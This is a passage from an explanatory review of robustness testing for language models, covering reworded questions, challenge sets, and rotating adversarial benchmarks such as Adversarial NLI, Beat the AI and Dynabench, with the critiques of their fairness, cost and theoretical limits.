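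Some of this loss is probably noise. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, including both GPT-4.1 and a tiny model that got 62.7% right. If one rewording in twenty had changed the problem, strong models would lose about this much however robust they were, and their most common answer to each problem would hardly change. GPT-4.1's accuracy by majority vote fell by only 0.4 points, which fits this explanation. The human check doesn't rule out that many faulty rewordings, although Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges led to the same conclusions. They also set the models to give their most probable answer every time, but models on a company's servers can still vary between identical runs, so the GPT models' figures may include some of this variation.

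Larger models were clearly more robust to rewriting on tasks they could do. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of GSM8K questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across rewordings fell from 17.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 4.1% for the largest (32 billion). Reasoning before answering also made models more consistent, but not fully so.

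Faghih and colleagues suggest having a model reword a question before answering it. On SimpleQA this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which they present as an improvement. For most of these models, though, the gain is too small to justify the increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Zhou and colleagues described the same shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly.

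Wording also affects multiple-choice tests. A common scoring method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and that probability depends partly on how the option is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tries several phrasings of each option and uses the most probable one. In tests of four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one. So some of the apparent difference in ability came from phrasing. However, three of the four models had no instruction tuning, and people who use chatbots don't pick answers by comparing the probabilities of fixed options.

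Two studies found little effect from changing the questions. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored facts about a user, reworded 50 items to check its results. On one type of failure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 70% to 64% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. On another type, GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. The largest of these changes amounts to four items. Stable averages could also hide changes on individual items, as they did for GPT-4.1. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between published and newly written questions or between two languages, but accuracy was close to 100% throughout, which left little room for a difference.

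The scoring method can also make prompted models seem more fragile than they are. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI items, GPT-4o's most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65% of its responses. The model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by ordinary accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this bias towards one answer.

### Which gaps closed?

The table shows scores on the older tests across generations of models. In the 2023 rows, "best fine-tuned" means the best result Gupta and colleagues obtained, and the original scores are calculated from the gaps they report. The 2017 and 2020 model scores for SQuAD are from Bowman's paper. SQuAD scores are F1, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

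| Test | Model | Year tested | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one distracting sentence | ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 |
| | BERT-Base | 2020 | 87 | 72 |
| | XLNet-Base | 2020 | 89 | 77 |
| | Best fine-tuned | 2023 | 93.8 | 85.0 |
| | People | 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| IMDb, edited reviews | BERT | 2020 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| | Best fine-tuned | 2023 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| BoolQ, edited items | RoBERTa | 2020 | 86.1 | 71.1 |
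| | Best fine-tuned | 2023 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| HANS | Best fine-tuned | 2023 | about 92 | at most 80.1 |
| | Fine-tuned models | 2025 | not given | at most 55.3 |
| Adversarial GLUE, five datasets | DeBERTa | 2021 | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 2023 | not given | 70.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds | Best fine-tuned | 2023 | about 92 | at most 56.4 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 2026 | 71.8 (MNLI) | 77.9 |

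Bowman was right about the size of the failures. The loss from a distracting sentence fell from 31 points to about 9 in six years, so the 2017 figure is poor evidence about later models. There is less support for his expectation that the failures would be of a different kind. The best fine-tuned models of 2023 still lost more than twice as many points to the same sentences as people did, and several still relied on shared words. The gap closed most clearly on the edited film reviews, but only for the best models, not for every model in use.

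The evidence on fine-tuned classifiers covers models only up to 13 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues state that they did not cover the largest models. It remains relevant to companies that still train small classifiers for a single job. The 2026 evidence on prompted models is thinner. Small losses on reworded questions are well documented up to GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model, and Grok's results come from 400 items per dataset. A search found no results for 2026 models on HANS, Adversarial GLUE or SQuAD with distracting sentences, though some may exist. High scores on these sets would now be hard to interpret anyway, because the models may have been trained on the test items.

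## How does rotating adversarial evaluation work, and what did it find?

Models may have been trained on the items in a challenge set, so one proposed remedy is to keep replacing the items. In rotating adversarial evaluation, also called dynamic adversarial benchmarking, people write items that the current best model gets wrong, developers train a better model on those items, and people then write new items that the better model gets wrong. Two groups tested the idea in 2019 and 2020, one on natural language inference (NLI) and one on question answering, and a public website called Dynabench then extended it to other tasks.

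### One round, step by step

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the full cycle three times with crowdworkers. One round had six steps.

1. A writer receives a premise and a target label. In one case the premise was a short biography of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, which mentions his assassination. The target label was "definitely correct", meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis.
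2. The writer makes up a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model. This writer chose "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia."
3. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each label. Here the model judged that the premise left the hypothesis open, so the writer had succeeded. The writer suggested that the model had not recognised the phrase "laid waste". When the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
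4. Two other people label each item that fooled the model. If they disagree with each other, a third person breaks the tie. The researchers discard the item if the checkers and the writer still disagree.
5. The researchers divide the items. The development and test sets contain only errors that the checkers confirmed. The training set also includes items that the model got right, which nobody checked. Some writers' items go only into the test set, so that a model can't profit from having learned those writers' habits.
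6. The researchers train a new model on the old and new data, and the next round starts with new premises.

Writers earned a bonus for every confirmed error, and Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

The main measure is the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirmed / all items that writers wrote.

In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on about 297 of every 1,000 items, and checkers confirmed 183 of these as model errors, a rate of 18.3%. Over all three rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so without them the measured error rate would have been about twice as high. Even the confirmed rate doesn't measure how often a model gets ordinary texts wrong, because the writers were paid to find its weaknesses.

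### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In round 1, writers tried to fool BERT-Large, which Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and MNLI. In round 2, the writers faced RoBERTa, which had more training data, including the round 1 items. The researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For round 3, the researchers added the round 2 items to the training data. Premises came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

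| Round | Model attacked | Items | Apparent errors | Validated model error rate | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, all texts | RoBERTa | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa | 20,320 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |

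The error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2. The higher limit on tries may explain part of the drop, because it kept writers working longer on premises where the model was hard to fool. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare, at least on Wikipedia text, where the limit was the same and the rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues were impressed that the rate had dropped below one in ten after three rounds, but thought there was a long way to go if untrained people could still fool the best models fairly easily.

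The table below shows how models scored on the three test sets and on ordinary NLI items. "Ordinary data" means SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | ordinary data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa | ordinary data and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
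| XLNet | ordinary data and all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| BERT | ordinary data and all three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | ordinary data and all three rounds | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

RoBERTa scored above 90% on both ordinary tests but below 50% on rounds 2 and 3, even after training on items from all three rounds. Only XLNet passed 50% on either round, with 50.7% on round 2. These models date from 2019. In 2026, Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% on a sample of the same test.

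In round 3, people confirmed model errors on only 8.6% of the writers' items, and the test set consists entirely of such errors. One model from the group used in that round scored 20.4% on it. Because the test set leaves out the items that the models got right, the low scores don't mean that RoBERTa got most of the writers' items wrong.

The test sets also disadvantaged the model that the writers had attacked. XLNet trailed RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI but beat it on rounds 2 and 3, when the writers were attacking RoBERTa. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share and that more training examples alone don't fix.

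### New items, new artifacts

Nie and colleagues also tested whether adversarial writing removes annotation artifacts. They trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI, and it scored 29% to 33% on the new test sets, no better than guessing. The clues it learned from the old datasets did not help on the new ones.

But when its training data included the new items, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.7% on round 1, 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. On rounds 2 and 3, the premise added less than three points to RoBERTa's score. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the test's difficulty, because a model trained only on their data still scored about 86% on MNLI. Their explanation is plausible, but a model that beats guessing by 9 to 16 points without reading the premise must be using clues in the hypotheses.

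The models had probably also picked up some habits of the writers whose items they trained on. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 49.7% on items by writers who appeared only in the test set, compared with 53.7% on the whole test set. XLNet and BERT show similar gaps. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but RoBERTa had no such gap when it had trained only on ordinary data.

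The writers also changed their methods. An expert annotator labelled 500 items from each round by the type of inference they required. Numbers and dates featured in 38% of round 1 items but 10% of round 3 items. The share of items that needed outside knowledge or additional facts, such as that Rwanda has no coast, rose from 53% to 63%. Writers may have used numbers less because the newer models handled them better, or because the premises in round 3 came from a wider range of sources. The expert considered the label ambiguous or debatable in only 3% to 4% of items.

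Training on the new items raised accuracy on the old tests only slightly. Nie and colleagues report a record 92.9% on SNLI, up from 91.6%, but RoBERTa had already reached 92.7% without any adversarial items, so most of the gain came from the model.

The new items helped more with some of the altered MNLI sets on which earlier models had failed. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by about four points on sentences with antonyms. Its scores changed by half a point or less on the word overlap and negation sets, which add phrases like "and true is true", so these two simple weaknesses remained after three rounds of people searching for flaws.

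### Stronger opponents for question writers

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to question answering. The study trained three models of increasing strength on SQuAD 1.1 and collected a separate set of 12,000 questions against each, instead of running successive rounds. Comparing the sets shows how the strength of the model affects the questions.

As in SQuAD, crowdworkers wrote questions on Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. The model then answered each question, and it won if the F1 between its answer and the worker's was above 40%. With this low threshold, a model that answered "New York City" instead of "New York" still won. Workers received $2.00 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model. Three other people then tried to answer each question in the development and test sets, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded any question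 that none of the three could answer.

| Model attacked | Model's F1 on SQuAD | Questions that beat the model | Average time per task | Questions that at least one checker answered | Human F1 | Best model F1 after training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 88.0% | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.4% | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.6% | 73.7 | 54.2 |

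Stronger models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were harder for people too. Human F1 fell by about five points from the BiDAF questions to the RoBERTa questions, while the best model's score fell by about 20 points. Writing questions took workers about three minutes longer against BERT than against BiDAF, but slightly less time against RoBERTa than against BERT.

The human scores in the table are lower than the official human score of 91.2 on SQuAD, partly because they compare one randomly chosen checker's answer with the writer's single answer, whereas SQuAD accepts several reference answers. The questions also share fewer words with the passage, and more of them require the reader to combine facts, recognise a paraphrase or use background knowledge.

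Some of the models' errors were due to chance in training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original BERT got no exact matches on the questions collected against it, because only questions it had failed were kept, but the retrained copies got 18.9% of them exactly right on average. Questions collected against a single copy of a model therefore include some that another copy would answer correctly. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using a group of models, as Nie and colleagues did in their later rounds.

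### What training on the new questions did

Bartolo and colleagues then trained models on the questions they had collected. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and on the questions written to beat RoBERTa. The SQuAD scores are lower than those above because the researchers kept only one reference answer per question.

| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD questions | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
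|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD and the questions that beat RoBERTa | 86.5 | 45.9 |
| All of SQuAD and all three new sets | 86.9 | 52.7 |

Models trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones, and the loss was larger when the writers had targeted a stronger model. RoBERTa lost almost 11 points on SQuAD when it trained only on questions written to fool it. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed the loss.

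Questions written against the much weaker BiDAF were almost as useful for training as those written against RoBERTa. But the BiDAF questions soon became less useful as a test. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on them, close to the human score of 78.5. BiDAF learned almost nothing from the new questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to about 20 when it trained on any one of the three new sets alone.

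### Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers opened Dynabench, a website for rotating adversarial evaluation, in September 2020 (Meta AI, *Introducing Dynabench*, 2020). Volunteers, linguists or paid crowdworkers type an item into a web page, see the model's answer immediately and can inspect which words influenced it (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021). Other people then check the items that fooled the model. Kiela and colleagues test the worst case instead of the average one because they want models that hold up in critical uses. They acknowledge that the new items may be unnatural and recommend combining them with ordinary ones.

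The site opened with four tasks. Adversarial NLI provided the first three NLI rounds, and *Beat the AI* provided the first round of question answering.

| Task | Rounds | Items | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

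Kiela and colleagues take these rates as clear evidence that language processing is far from solved. But the NLI figure can't be the rate for all 170,294 items, because the first three rounds account for 169,265 of them and have an overall rate of 9.5%. Even if all the remaining 1,029 items were confirmed errors, the combined rate would be only about 10%.

The numbers do fit if the rates cover only the newest round. In that round, 342 errors among the 1,029 new NLI items gives 33.24%, and 137 errors among the 406 new question-answering items gives 33.74%. If so, the large item counts make the rates look more precise than they are. The margin of error would be about three percentage points either way for NLI and five for question answering.

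It would also mean the NLI error rate rose from 8.6% in round 3 to 33% in round 4. That doesn't show that models had become worse, because round 4 used different Wikipedia articles and a pair of models with different architectures, and collected its items through the new site. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing error rates between tasks, and the same caution applies to rounds that differ this much.

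For the sentiment task, the researchers compared sentences from two groups of workers. One group wrote sentences from scratch, and the other edited a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences had more varied language, and workers usually changed them substantially. Starting from real text may therefore make adversarial items less artificial.

### Four rounds of hate speech

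The hate speech project tested whether the method helps on items from outside the project's own rounds. It started with a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. Because online hate is hard to judge, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of crowdworkers, and gave them support and feedback throughout. The analysts wrote statements that the model would misclassify, and the researchers retrained the model after each round.

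From round 2 on, analysts also slightly altered about half of the entries to flip the correct label, as Gardner and colleagues did for contrast sets. This reduced the risk that the model would learn the habits of a small group of writers. The model's error rate fell over the four rounds, and the later models were the most accurate on every round's items.

The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a suite of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. HateCheck is not drawn from the four rounds, so this score is better evidence of progress than a falling error rate, which could also occur because writers got tired or repeated their tricks. But like CheckList's failure rates, the 94% doesn't show how often the model would misjudge real posts.

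### Dynatask and the later history

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* removed most of that work, and Facebook AI (2021) made it free to outside researchers in September 2021. According to Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), a researcher using *Dynatask* writes a short configuration file that lists the type of input (such as text or an image), the type of output and the scoring rule. The system creates the pages for writers and checkers, runs the models and produces a leaderboard. Researchers recruit and pay their own crowdworkers, and can change the passages and models for each new round.

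Developers upload the model itself instead of its answers, so the site can test it on every dataset for a task, including ones added later. The leaderboard combines accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, with weights that users can set. In one question-answering example, a program that always returns the whole passage had the highest fairness score of the ten entries, presumably because it ignores the question. It scored 5.99 F1 on accuracy and ranked last overall.

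By 2022, 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed 559,229 items to 24 tasks. The tasks had gone through 38 rounds of data collection, fewer than two each on average, which means many had hardly rotated. Some tasks did not collect items on the site. For example, the organisers of a machine translation competition with over 10,000 language pairs used it only to run and rank the models.

Dynabench and its code repository have moved from Facebook to MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks for AI hardware and software. MLCommons set up a working group for Dynabench and later merged it with DataPerf, a project on the quality of training and test data, to form a group called Data-centric ML Research. One of its three chairs is Max Bartolo, the lead author of *Beat the AI*.

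It is unclear how active Dynabench is now. A November 2025 copy of the MLCommons *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* page lists plans to support the existing tasks, add three new ones a year, adapt the site for experiments with large language models and find a sustainable funding model. A June 2026 copy of the MLCommons home page does not mention Dynabench among the consortium's main activities. A search found neither a new round of items from 2026 nor an announcement that the platform had closed.

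## Is rotating adversarial evaluation the right remedy?

Rotating adversarial evaluation is good for finding a model's weaknesses but poor for ranking models, and its record as a source of training data is mixed. Its supporters and critics agree that the static benchmarks were failing but disagree about whether a test made of one model's mistakes can replace them.

### The case for it

The Dynabench website, as Bowman and Dahl quote it, lists four complaints about static benchmarks: they saturate, they have artifacts, researchers overfit on them, and they can be deceiving. The overfitting complaint is weak for SQuAD, where Miller and colleagues found almost no score inflation from reusing the test set. The evidence for the other three is strong.

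Kiela and colleagues argue that a test stays informative as long as people can still find errors in models' answers. GLUE and SuperGLUE stopped separating the best models from people within two years of their release, but GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020. The error rate is also easy to interpret because it measures how well a model holds up against people trying to trick it.

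Bowman and Dahl accept the complaints but reject this remedy. In their view, collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

### A test made of one model's mistakes

Suppose a source supplies 1,000 items, and models A and B each get 100 of them wrong. Their errors are independent, so both get about 10 of the same items wrong. Model C has the same error rate, also makes independent errors, and nobody has attacked it.

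| Test | Items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Only A's errors | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Only B's errors | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Errors of A or B | 190 | 47 | 47 | 90 |

The three models are equally good, but the one chosen as the target of the attack will lose. A model's score on a test made of A's errors depends only on how many of those errors it shares, so even a much worse model, wrong on 30% of all items, would score 70 and beat A easily.

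Real models' errors are not independent. If B made 60 of A's 100 mistakes, it would answer 40 of those 100 questions correctly instead of 90, and the distortion would be smaller. But XLNet's lead over RoBERTa on the Adversarial NLI rounds written against RoBERTa showed that some distortion remains.

Bowman and Dahl worry that adversarial evaluation can reward a model for being different from the attacked model without being better. For example, a developer can top the leaderboard by pretraining a model on text that the attacked model never saw, so that the two make different mistakes.

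Kiela and colleagues reply that writers can attack several models with different architectures at once, as they do in the fourth inference round on Dynabench. They add that scores on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. In the example, attacking both A and B puts those two level but leaves C 43 points ahead. Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a group of strong models approximates future ones well enough, which is reasonable only if future models share many of the group's errors.

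A simpler fix is to measure errors as a share of all the items people wrote, as the validated model error rate does. A and B would then each have a 10% error rate. The comparison is fair only if similar writers attack both models with similar effort, and the rounds of an ordinary rotating benchmark don't meet that condition.

### Skills that drop out of the test

Keeping only the items a model gets wrong also removes the ones it can already handle. If the attacked model never makes a mistake with negation, the test will contain no negation, and a later model that fails on negation will lose no points for it. Bowman and Dahl argue that this narrows the test and makes it harder to defend as a measure of the whole task.

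*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) shows the narrowing in an experiment. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages with nearly identical instructions, so differences between their questions come from the presence of the model.

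The table counts opening words in three development sets of 1,130 questions each, all connected with the BERT group.

| First word | Written without a model | Written to fool BERT, random sample | Written to fool BERT, successful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Questions about dates fell by two thirds. Selection accounts for only about half of that drop, because the random sample already has fewer of them. Writers apparently noticed that BERT was good at dates and asked about them less. The same thing happened with ELECTRA, where "when" questions fell from 223 to 157 in the random sample and to 86 among the successful questions.

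Kiela and colleagues answer this objection by keeping the old tests. They compare a benchmark to a software project, where writing new tests is no reason to discard old ones. They recommend scoring each model on every round and on any good static test, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. That would bring back the missing dates, but mainly through the static tests, since each adversarial round leaves out whatever its target model did well.

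### How such sets rank models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the selection problem on a larger scale. They used adversarial filtering, in which a program picks hard items out of an existing dataset. This takes much less work than writing new items, so they could repeat the process with 18 models as the adversary, or attacked model.

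The filter, AFLite, works in rounds. The researchers first train the adversary briefly and use it to turn each item into a list of numbers. They then fit many simple classifiers to random parts of the training data and run them on the test items. The program removes an item as too easy if more than a set share of the classifiers get it right, and repeats this until few easy items remain. Phang and colleagues applied AFLite to the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

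Test sets were harder when stronger models were used as adversaries to filter them. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary, and on SNLI and MNLI the strongest adversaries distorted it most. Nearly every model ranked lower on test sets filtered with that same model, usually by several places, and none ranked higher.

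Phang and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for the unstable rankings. Once a filter has removed every item that a strong model answers easily, all models score close to chance, and a handful of items can move a model several places. On MNLI the scores fell into a band of about ten points. This explains some of the instability, but a test on which models mostly guess is still not useful for ranking them. The explanation also doesn't account for why the adversary does so badly.

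The filter also kept a larger share of disputed items. Five crowdworkers had labelled each SNLI and MNLI item, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the items that remained. Some of these items are probably hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but Phang and colleagues could not tell which were which. They suggest that such items could still be useful if researchers scored models against the full distribution of human answers, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had proposed.

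This objection applies more to filtering than to Dynabench's method, where other people check each new item. Phang and colleagues had much less data on the human-written sets, because only two of the models they studied, BERT and RoBERTa, had also served as targets. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models were near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better. Phang and colleagues don't reject adversarial tests, but they advise researchers to evaluate many models and never to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that helped build it.

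### Unnatural items, changing yardsticks and cost

Crowdworkers paid to fool a model write odd sentences, and a model that handles those may not handle ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues call this a real risk. They point out that crowdworkers' sentences were never natural, because nobody wrote them to communicate anything. They propose using edited real sentences and mixing adversarial and ordinary items in both training and testing.

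A test that keeps changing also makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's. Kiela and colleagues answer that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where an annual competition uses new texts each year and nobody compares a 2016 score with one from 2014. Dynabench can compare old and new models by testing stored models on new items, but only while someone keeps the old models running.

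Rotating adversarial evaluation could also make progress go in circles. If writers concentrate on the newest weakness, developers may build models that forget what earlier models knew. Keeping all the rounds would expose the forgetting, and Kiela and colleagues expect writers to fix any weakness "in the limit" by exploiting it again.

Adversarial items cost more than ordinary ones. A validated item cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, according to figures Kiela and colleagues obtained from the datasets' makers. At those rates, a 20,000-item test would cost about $20,000 if adversarial and $10,000 to $13,000 if not. The difference is small compared with the more than $1 million that Bowman and Dahl estimated for a static test large enough to separate very accurate models. But adversarial items become more expensive as models improve, because writers need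 more attempts to find one the model gets wrong.

Kiela and colleagues bet that adversarial tests would last longer and so be worth the extra money. Adversarial NLI did last, since Grok 4.7 still missed more than a fifth of the items it tried in 2026. Part of the reason is that the test was built only from items that models had gotten wrong, so scores started low.

Adversarial evaluation is also harder to apply to generated text, a limit that has become more important since 2021. Dynabench's first tasks all had answers that a program could mark right or wrong, such as a label or a span of text. When a model writes a whole paragraph, someone has to judge whether it has failed. Kiela and colleagues suggested asking the person who wrote the test example whether the text was good enough, or turning the task into multiple choice, and left the rest to further research.

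### Does it produce better models?

Supporters also hoped that models trained on adversarial items would learn fewer shortcuts, and Kaushik and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. Each worker wrote five questions per passage for $0.75, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that did. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers built three training sets from the BERT group, with the same number of questions per passage and about 11,300 in total. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another contained a random sample of questions that workers had written to fool it, and the third contained ordinary questions. They trained three kinds of model ten times on each set and tested them on other researchers' data. The table shows exact-match scores for RoBERTa on five of these tests.

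| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to beat RoBERTa (*Beat the AI*) | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

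Adversarial training helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt elsewhere. It also helped on DROP, whose makers had likewise accepted only questions that a model got wrong. The losses were larger for BERT. On 9 of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after ordinary training than after adversarial training, and on 6 of those the difference was more than ten points.

Training on the random sample of attempts usually gave better results on both kinds of test than training on only the successful ones. The model's influence on the writers' questions therefore mattered more than whether a particular question fooled it. Keeping only the successful attempts narrowed the training set further.

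Mixing in ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, removed much of the harm. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each set, RoBERTa scored 65.3 on SQuAD with the random adversarial sample and 66.6 with the ordinary one. It scored higher with the adversarial sample on BioASQ (45.7 against 43.1) but lower on NewsQA (41.6 against 44.2). With mixed training, adversarial questions were thus roughly as useful as ordinary ones on outside data, but they showed no general advantage that would justify paying more for them.

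Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that the benefits come later, and ran 20. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, on subjects such as sound and yellow fever. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses and said whether the passage implied them. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each round took about a day, and each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round.

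The researchers also needed a test that favoured none of the groups. Three of them and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without using a model, then dropped 21 that too many workers labelled incorrectly. People averaged 93.2% on the remaining 979.

For the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary items did best on this test. Their accuracy then levelled off, while models trained on adversarial items kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on items written against an updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary items. It had about 10% less training data, because more adversarial items failed the label check (6,911 of 11,000 passed, against 7,684 of the ordinary items). The model trained on items written against an unchanging opponent scored in between. Adversarial items also had more varied wording and grammar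 and fewer annotation artifacts.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first. Their result is good evidence that a few rounds are too few to judge the method, but weaker evidence against the main finding of Kaushik and colleagues, which concerned text from other sources. The 20-round study trained and tested its models on the same ten passages, so nobody knows whether the advantage of adversarial data would carry over to other passages. Both studies also used models of BERT's generation.

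### How much the rounds can guarantee

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked whether repeated rounds must lead to better models even under ideal conditions. They assume that every item has one correct label, that writers find all the current model's errors, and that developers can build a model with an error rate of at most ε on any mixture of items they receive. Each new mixture combines, in equal parts, the original items and the errors of every model so far. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

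If developers could reach zero error on every mixture, three rounds would be enough. Each model would be correct wherever an earlier one was wrong, so no two models would share a mistake, and a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

The argument still holds approximately when the error rate ε is small. In the simplest case, the original items already represent everything of interest.

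1. Model 1 is wrong on at most a share ε of the items.
2. Half of model 2's mixture consists of model 1's mistakes. Even if all of model 2's errors fall in that half, it gets at most 2ε of those mistakes wrong. The two models therefore share errors on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all items.
3. Model 3's mixture has three equal parts, so it is wrong on at most 3ε of any part. It shares at most 3ε² with model 1. Model 2 may be wrong on up to 2ε of all items, so models 2 and 3 share at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε².

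The vote goes wrong only where at least two of the models are wrong, which is at most

2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

of the items. If ε is 1%, this is 0.11%, a large improvement. If ε is 10%, the limit is 11%, and the guarantee is worthless. The method therefore promises most to models that are already accurate.

Further rounds have no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the items or votes, there are cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8. This contradicts the hope that writers will fix every weakness given enough rounds. The error can persist because each new round shrinks the share of older items in the mixture. With 20 equal parts and a target error ε of 5%, a model could get an entire part wrong and still meet its target.

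A proof that bad cases exist doesn't show that they are common, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process without human writers. They used only the CIFAR-10 pictures and SNLI sentence pairs that a first model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then trained a series of models, each time giving more weight to the items that earlier models had got wrong. In 100 runs on the pictures and 50 on the sentences, the average error of the models' combined vote levelled off above zero, and the picture runs that started badly stayed bad.

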